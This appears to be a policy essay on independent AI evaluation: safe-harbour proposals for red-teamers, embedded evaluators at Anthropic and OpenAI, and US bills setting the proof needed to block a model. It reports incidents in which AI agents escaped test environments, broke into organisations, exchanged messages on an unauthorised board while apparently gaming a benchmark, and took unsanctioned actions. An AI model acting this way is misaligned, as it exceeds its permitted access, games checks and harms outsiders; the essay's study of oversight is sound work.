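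Developers can grant more access. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and relaxed some external safeguards to do so, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the nonprofit evaluator reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But the developers gave this access voluntarily. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's staff called their early work informal and asked for formal commitments on access. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* found that access still depended on the developer's discretion.

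### Account bans and the safe-harbour proposal

Researchers without an agreement may break the terms of service by running their tests. In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, reported that the terms of several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests. A developer could sue the researcher, or close their account without giving a reason.

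Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In one case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's accounts without warning. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

This evidence is suggestive but not systematic. Much of it comes from informal discussions with colleagues, and the researchers withheld most details to protect people's anonymity. They also noted that the sample leaves out anyone the rules deterred from starting. A count of suspensions is therefore a poor measure of how much research never took place.

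"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under US computer-crime and copyright laws. The researchers would have to respect privacy, avoid damaging systems, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for a set time, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to penalise the researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal and restore any access it had removed by mistake.

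The legal protection depends on researchers' conduct, so a student with no credentials could claim it, while publishing other people's data would disqualify even a professor. The company alone would not decide whether somebody had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues also suggested letting universities and nonprofits vouch for researchers through traceable accounts, which would spare developers much of the vetting.

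One objection is that a criminal could pose as a researcher, and a later finding of bad faith would come too late if the model had already supplied the attack. This objection is weak for the public interface, because the proposal would protect the account without obliging the developer to switch off its filters, so an impostor would get no more help than any other customer. The objection is much stronger for versions without safeguards, where checking people beforehand makes sense.

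OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, though the scope remained unclear. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that experts at a workshop were still asking for these protections seven months after the paper. Since then, the most visible changes have been programmes that admit selected people. Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals gives researchers a proper application route, but the company can still withdraw access at its sole discretion, which is much the same condition that Longpre and colleagues had objected to two years earlier.

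### When tests reached real systems

The best-known accident is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR investigated it with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR gives a slightly different account, in which the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

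On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April. The models had reached the internet from misconfigured environments that should have been sealed off. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Outside testers had incidents too. Irregular, which assessed Astra, had them in tests for Meta and Google. The UK's AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent of the runs. At that rate, 50 further runs would have about a 99 percent chance of at least one unsanctioned action. The actual risk varies with the model and the task, and many unsanctioned actions may do no damage, but a laboratory that runs thousands of such tests has to plan for them.

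The case for restricting tests is therefore serious. To measure how well a model can hack, testers give it tools and a difficult goal and weaken its safeguards, and this combination can easily cause an accident. The people harmed did not take part in the test and could not refuse. Stronger models may also escape from environments that contained earlier models. Unlike most arguments for licensing, this one does not rely on a forecast, because real organisations have already suffered break-ins.

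Anthropic responded by halting external cyber evaluations, a step it announced on August 31, and later restarted them. A temporary halt is proportionate if the developer uses the time to repair the test environments. It also has a safety drawback, because no outsider can look for dangerous abilities in the meantime.

Letting outsiders test only finished models would be worse. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was seeking deeper access at the time, but its point about timing is correct.

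### What a licence would have prevented

A government could respond to these accidents by licensing testers, approving test environments, or requiring everyone to contain their tests and report failures.

| Requirement | Effect on accidents like those of 2026 | Burden on small testers |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for the tester | Small, because the organisations involved would probably have qualified | Heavy, since they need credentials and time to apply |
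| Approval of the test environment | Good against wrong settings, weaker against unknown flaws | Heavy, unless they can use a shared facility |
| Containment rules and incident reports | Good if testers follow them | Moderate, and almost none for simple chatbot tests |

The failures happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers; Irregular, a specialist testing company; and AISI, a government institute. A licensing authority would have been very unlikely to reject these four and approve better testers. If the licence checked only testers' identity and qualifications, r in the break-even rule would be close to zero for these accidents. The authority could add conditions on containment, but then the conditions, not the vetting, would prevent the accidents, and the government could impose them without a licence.

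Writing the qualifications would also be difficult, because the science is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that results become more variable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. An authority that approved testers based on today's methods might exclude the people inventing better ones.

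Vetting people helps against deliberate misuse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack, and that evaluators who work for several companies may pass on secrets. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Developers therefore have good reason to check an evaluator's staff and security before granting deeper access. They can do that by contract, and a public licence would add little unless developers vetted badly.

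Approving the test environment would better address what went wrong. Similarly, the work permitted in a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens depends on the building's containment as well as the scientist's training. An independent engineer who tried to reach the internet from inside Anthropic's test environments would probably have found the open connection. But the engineer might have missed whatever allowed OpenAI's agents to get out, so somebody also has to watch the test and be able to stop it immediately.

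Incident reports let one laboratory learn from another's accident. If somebody had noticed and reported Anthropic's problem in April, OpenAI would have had three months to check its own tests. Voluntary reporting has been inconsistent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The public had heard of only a few of these alleged incidents.

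The accidents therefore justify regulating experiments much more than licensing people. Someone who types questions into a public chatbot should need no permission, but someone who gives a model hacking tools and weakens its safeguards should have to contain the test, monitor it and report any escape. Requiring prior approval of the test environment is reasonable for the riskiest tests, in which one of the strongest hacking models works unsupervised for hours or days. These duties should apply to developers first, since they run the largest tests with the newest models.

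### California's registry and certification bills

California legislators have proposed schemes for auditors that address a different problem: whether the public can trust an audit. Under AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, AI auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and the public could report auditors' misconduct. The agency would register auditors rather than license them, because it would not assess their competence. Anthropic's proposed bill also contains a registry of evaluators.

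A registry costs little and makes dishonest auditors easier to trace. But registration does not give auditors access to a model, and a registered auditor with a week of black-box access will miss the same problems as an unregistered one. If registration later became a condition for all testing, it would exclude people who have no client and don't intend to sell audits.

SB 813, as introduced that year, resembles Dean Ball's plan to give companies some protection in lawsuits if they obtain private certification. The bill would give auditors more leverage than a registry does, because they could refuse to certify a company that withheld information.

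### Evaluators inside the companies

After the summer's accidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on September 12, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and speak to the people who build it.

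Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-level access in October, as its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. Anthropic's access for outside evaluators has three tiers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and may publish without approval. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the first.

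OpenAI named four groups in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. Transluce, a research nonprofit, is checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is to help monitor training.

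| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff, with selected models, records and employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

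METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these, though its team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. In return, the team must not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

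OpenAI gives assessors less access than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can freely discuss its work only with employees OpenAI approved in advance, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

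Apollo's terms also include an unusual condition. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it lets the company keep an employee's warning out of a report if Apollo cannot verify it independently. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, still welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible. That is a fair verdict, since OpenAI gave them access voluntarily.

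Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that the law lets a developer, unlike a bank, choose its evaluators, negotiate what they may see, and end the arrangement after a bad report.

### Money, access and the freedom to criticise

Confidentiality was the hardest point in the negotiations. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that prevents an evaluator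 from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Companies have secrets to protect, and an evaluator who moves between rivals could carry those secrets from one to another. But a fact about training can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger. Giving evaluators the right to dispute a redaction in public is a useful compromise, because readers then know that something is missing without learning the secret itself.

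The Hugging Face inquiry offers the clearest evidence of how depending on developers for access affects evaluators. The researchers first had two days at OpenAI and eventually spent six there, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings and praised the access they finally got. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious accidents influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation, and so would not have had this worry.

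Six days were also too few for the amount of material. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, which it considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

Employees may be afraid to help outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Public evidence does not establish who is right, but such a dispute can discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators even if the dismissals were justified. Legally protecting employees who speak to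 an approved evaluator would improve inspections more than licensing the evaluator would.

Payment creates another conflict. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that the companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, and Accenture plainly does not meet that requirement. Goodfire's independence is also open to question because Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

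Independent funding for evaluators exists on a smaller scale. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not rely on developers' fees, though it still needs their permission to test their models. A better system would have every large developer pay into a common fund and let a public body or an independent board appoint the evaluators, so that no developer could reward a friendly evaluator with another contract.

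### The researchers left outside

Embedded evaluation concentrates access in a few organisations. Their staff, however skilled, know one another, read the same papers and often use similar methods. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outsiders found in released models, including jailbreaks that work in languages with little training data. A small team in San Francisco could easily overlook such flaws.

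Suppose ten established teams each have an independent 20 percent chance of finding a certain flaw. The chance that they all miss it is about 11 percent. If 100 outsiders also look, each with an independent 2 percent chance of finding it, the chance that everyone misses it falls to about 1.4 percent. The outsiders help less if they all try the same things, but more if the established teams do. A licensing rule that excluded outsiders would therefore leave more flaws undetected, even if each outsider were much less skilled than a professional.

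Many researchers already can't afford to test frontier models. At Project Glasswing's prices, 122 full-length runs of AISI's simulated network attack would cost about $305,000 to $1.5 million. Free credits would help, but a developer that chooses who gets them also chooses who can scrutinize its models.

Researchers without permission can still test open-weight models, since nobody can revoke their access to models they have downloaded. In 2024 much independent red-teaming already focused on Meta's Llama models for this reason, along with OpenAI's widely used models. That work is valuable, but it provides little evidence about the safeguards on closed models that millions of people use. It also offers no protection against accidents, since someone who runs an open model at home can give it hacking tools without asking anyone.

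A licensing scheme would keep many students and independent researchers involved if it let universities and nonprofits vouch for them. A university could approve a student's project within days, provide a sealed environment for the risky part, and take responsibility for misuse of its accounts. Independent researchers would need a nonprofit willing to do the same, and developers would have to let organisations that criticise them vouch for researchers.

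## Bills that set the proof needed to block a model

An outside evaluator who finds a dangerous ability can warn the developer, and sometimes the public, but cannot stop the model's release. In autumn 2026 members of Congress were considering at least three proposals to give somebody that power: a draft bill from Anthropic, the FRONTIER Act in the House, and a draft that three senators were negotiating. None would make developers get permission before each release, so the important questions are who could block one and what they would have to show.

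### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic gave its draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained a copy in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

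Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Commerce could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. Commerce could not suspend the model without the court, and no other department or official could suspend it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

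Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft bill's aim as blocking a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", in a reply to critics quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. This standard is more practical than a number of deaths, because testers can measure what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail, but not how many people it will kill.

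Press accounts do not specify what the judge would have to find, or how sure the judge would have to be. Suppose a judge is 95 percent sure that a model carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If the law required proof that catastrophe was more likely than not, the judge could not block the model, despite strong proof of the 1 percent risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The bill has the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as Anthropic's draft, but covers more ways of reaching them, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers cases where a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

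The bill contains a test of marginal risk. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and information does not count if people can find something very similar from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one, which stops each release from lowering the standard for the next. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, since help that anyone can get from a downloaded open-weight model is arguably publicly available.

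The secretary of commerce could issue two kinds of order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

- **A provisional order** needs only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order expires after 45 days at most, and the secretary cannot repeat it on the same facts.
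- **A final order** needs a written finding with facts and reasons. If the department has published relevant test methods, it must apply them first. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A developer can demand a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and is entitled to a decision within 30 days of applying. At the hearing, the secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase. The department also judges its own order, because the secretary or an officer he chooses decides the outcome.

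No court can intervene before there is a final order, except on constitutional claims. After that, a court can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge asks whether the secretary's decision was reasonable, not whether it was correct. A developer could therefore lose a model for 45 days, more than twice as long as the June order against Fable 5 lasted, before a court looked at the evidence.

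The bill would still correct much of what went wrong in June. An order would have to describe the circumstances that create the risk and state what would end the restriction. It could cover a single function or group of customers. The secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift an order, and would have to send each one to Congress within three days.

No federal official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who instead cited the need to keep a model from foreign intelligence services could argue that export law still applied.

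The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from requiring developers to get approval for frontier models as a way to reduce catastrophic risks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this part is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill, states could no longer require the kind of licence that the Montana standard would test.

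### The Senate draft and the prospects of all three

Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were discussing a different approach. It would let the secretary of commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. They were also considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model, and companies could challenge such a decision in court.

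This duty of care requires test results, security records and incident reports, which any developer can produce, unlike proof that a model is harmless. Its weakness is that the negotiators had not publicly defined "reasonable". If Commerce could block a model merely because the developer's paperwork was inadequate, the duty would start to resemble a licence.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
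|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | The same thresholds in a single incident, from a wider range of weapons, crimes and loss of control | Severe risks from AI models, with no published threshold |
| Standard of proof | A foreseeable, imminent risk; the degree of certainty is unclear | A preliminary determination for a provisional order, a written finding for a final one, and "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Under discussion; developers would have to show reasonable precautions |
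| Decision-maker | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | The secretary of commerce | Commerce, with a possible role for federal courts |
| Duration | No time limit reported | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Not settled |
| Appeal | Presumably the ordinary appeal from a district court | Hearing at Commerce, then the district court in Washington and its appeals court | Challenge in federal court |

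The FRONTIER Act has advanced furthest, though not far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to committee on July 23. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the House could vote on a combined AI bill in December.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks were at a standstill on September 29. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. On November 5, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. Going by these latest accounts, December begins with one bill in committee and two drafts that nobody has introduced. A bill that does not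 pass before this Congress ends in early January has to start again, and President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules.

### How likely the harm has to be

None of these thresholds specifies how probable the harm must be. The break-even rule can help an official decide that. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that suspending a model costs $100 million and removes 80 percent of the expected harm, and that no cheaper measure would remove any of it. The suspension is worth its cost if p > C / (rH):

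- For a harm of $1 billion, p must exceed $100 million / (0.8 × $1 billion), or 12.5 percent.
- For a harm of $100 billion, p must exceed $100 million / (0.8 × $100 billion), or 0.125 percent.

Each tenfold increase in the harm makes the probability needed to block a model ten times smaller. At $10 trillion, a chance of one in 80,000 is enough. Nobody can run a test that distinguishes one in 80,000 from one in eight million, so an official with no evidence that a harm is likely can always imagine a larger one.

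A developer could do the same in reverse by claiming that the suspended model had a one in 80,000 chance of discovering a treatment worth $10 trillion. That would add $125 million to the expected cost of the suspension, more than doubling it. When both sides imagine numbers this large, the result depends on which numbers they choose, and only evidence about the probabilities can settle the matter.

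Dividing the harm into steps makes such evidence easier to find. For the $100 billion harm, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a capable group attempts a biological attack during the year. If it does, there is a 20 percent chance that the model supplies the help the group lacks, and then a 5 percent chance that the attack succeeds. Multiplying these gives 0.1 percent, slightly too little to justify the suspension. If a laboratory trial raises the estimate for the second step to 80 percent, the total rises to 0.4 percent, more than three times what is needed. If the trial lowers it to 2 percent, the total falls to 0.01 percent. An evaluator can supply evidence on this second step, but the first requires intelligence about attackers and the third requires knowledge of biology.

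The result also depends on the alternatives. If a better filter would remove 75 percent of the harm at almost no cost, the suspension would remove only 5 percentage points more. The suspension would then not be worth its cost for the $1 billion harm, even if that harm were certain. For the $100 billion harm, the probability needed to justify the suspension would rise from 0.125 to 2 percent.

The FRONTIER Act requires something close to this calculation from evaluators, who must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. But this standard doesn't apply to emergency orders. The secretary needs only a "foreseeable and material" risk that is also imminent to issue one, even if a milder corrective action is available. Montana's law and the EU's power to restrict a model both require restrictions to be necessary, at least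 on paper, and one added sentence would extend that requirement to the FRONTIER Act.

### What "imminent" means

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the harm may come much later. A developer's lawyers would probably argue for the narrower everyday meaning, in which the disaster itself is about to happen.

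A group might use a model to plan a biological weapon and then need 18 months of laboratory work. If the harm itself must be close, Commerce would have to wait until about the seventeenth month, when the group would already have its instructions and suspending the model would prevent almost nothing. On the literal reading, Commerce could act in the first month if it had evidence that the model gave that kind of help.

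Some slow harms would not count on either reading. Suppose criminals use a model in 400 separate attacks on hospitals, each causing $5 million in damage. The total is $2 billion, but no attack comes close to $1 billion, and the FRONTIER Act counts only the damage from a "single incident". The government could argue that a coordinated campaign is one incident, but it could hardly argue this if 400 unconnected gangs carried out the attacks.

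The bill covers development and internal use, so the government does not have to wait until a model is released. If a finished model can take over hospital networks and the developer plans to release it next week without adequate safeguards, the risk is impending in any ordinary sense. An unfinished model that might acquire this ability next year is a much weaker case, because the evidence is only a forecast. For that model, further tests at agreed points in training would be a better response than an emergency order.

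The narrower reading fails most clearly for open-weight models. An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not reach thousands of strangers who had already downloaded the weights. Even if the likely attack is a year away, an order may achieve nothing unless it takes effect before the weights are published.

Congress could avoid this dispute by defining a risk as imminent when waiting for more evidence would probably mean missing the last good chance to prevent the harm. The government could abuse that definition, since publishing any model's weights is irreversible, so it should also need evidence about the specific model's abilities and safeguards.

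Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This is a good criticism of the emergency power, although the bill contains some tools for acting earlier. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety plans and could order extra assessments of the largest developers.

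### Is the threshold too high?

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that it does not cover AI-powered fraud at all. The FRONTIER Act would cover some fraud, because it includes theft by false pretences, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the loss exceeds $1 billion.

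One reply is that a suspension is an extreme measure, and that other laws deal with smaller harms. Police can arrest a fraudster, and victims can sue. In the invented example, a suspension that costs $100 million could never be worthwhile to prevent a harm of $50 million. The critics also sometimes make the threshold sound higher than it is. The test concerns a risk, so nobody has to wait for 50 people to die, and serious injuries count as well as deaths.

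This reply is persuasive for suspending a whole model, but not for a narrow restriction. Suppose that turning off one function costs $1 million and removes 80 percent of a possible $50 million harm. Turning it off is worthwhile if the probability of that harm exceeds 2.5 percent. Yet the secretary would have to meet the same threshold for this small step as for suspending the whole model. A lower threshold for narrow restrictions would address much of the objection without making it easier to take a model off the market.

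### Evaluators paid by developers

Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes this as a conflict of interest. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, compares private testing firms to the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis, which gave top grades to risky mortgage securities and were paid by the banks that sold them. He prefers something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which has its own standards and has long tested how products fail.

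A fixed fee removes only the most obvious incentive to write a favorable report, because a developer may still respond to a harsh one by choosing another evaluator next time. Suppose an evaluator has a contract worth $10 million a year. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing that contract by 30 percentage points, it reduces the evaluator's expected income by $3 million a year.

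The FRONTIER Act has stronger protections. Its evaluators must hold a federal licence, show that they are independent of the AI industry, and report their sources of funding. The government can order a second assessment to check the findings of the first. An evaluator can lose its licence for approving a model whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

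The bill weakens this pressure by protecting licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is sensible, because few organisations would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But an evaluator that was merely careless would risk little more than its licence.

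### A bill written by a company it would regulate

Anthropic has an obvious interest in how easily the government can shut down a model, particularly after June. The blogger thezvi argues in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, had already asked Congress in a letter to Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also wanted states to remain free to go further.

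Cimino replied that congressional offices had wanted to see what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi quotes, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives the government almost no power to write detailed rules and a narrower emergency power. He adds that somebody who takes safety seriously might still accept these limits if they did not trust the executive branch, since these are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. Bullock considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information and on keeping auditors continuously employed.

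Anthropic would benefit from requiring a judge's approval, but that does not make the argument for it wrong. A small developer without political connections in Washington would benefit too. If waiting for a judge would be too slow, Congress could let the secretary suspend a model for a week or two and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

Anthropic's position on state law is harder to defend. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June the company opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as its own framework. But its draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, while giving federal officials little power to replace them with detailed rules. After the criticism, Cimino said Anthropic would revise this part to clarify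 that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.
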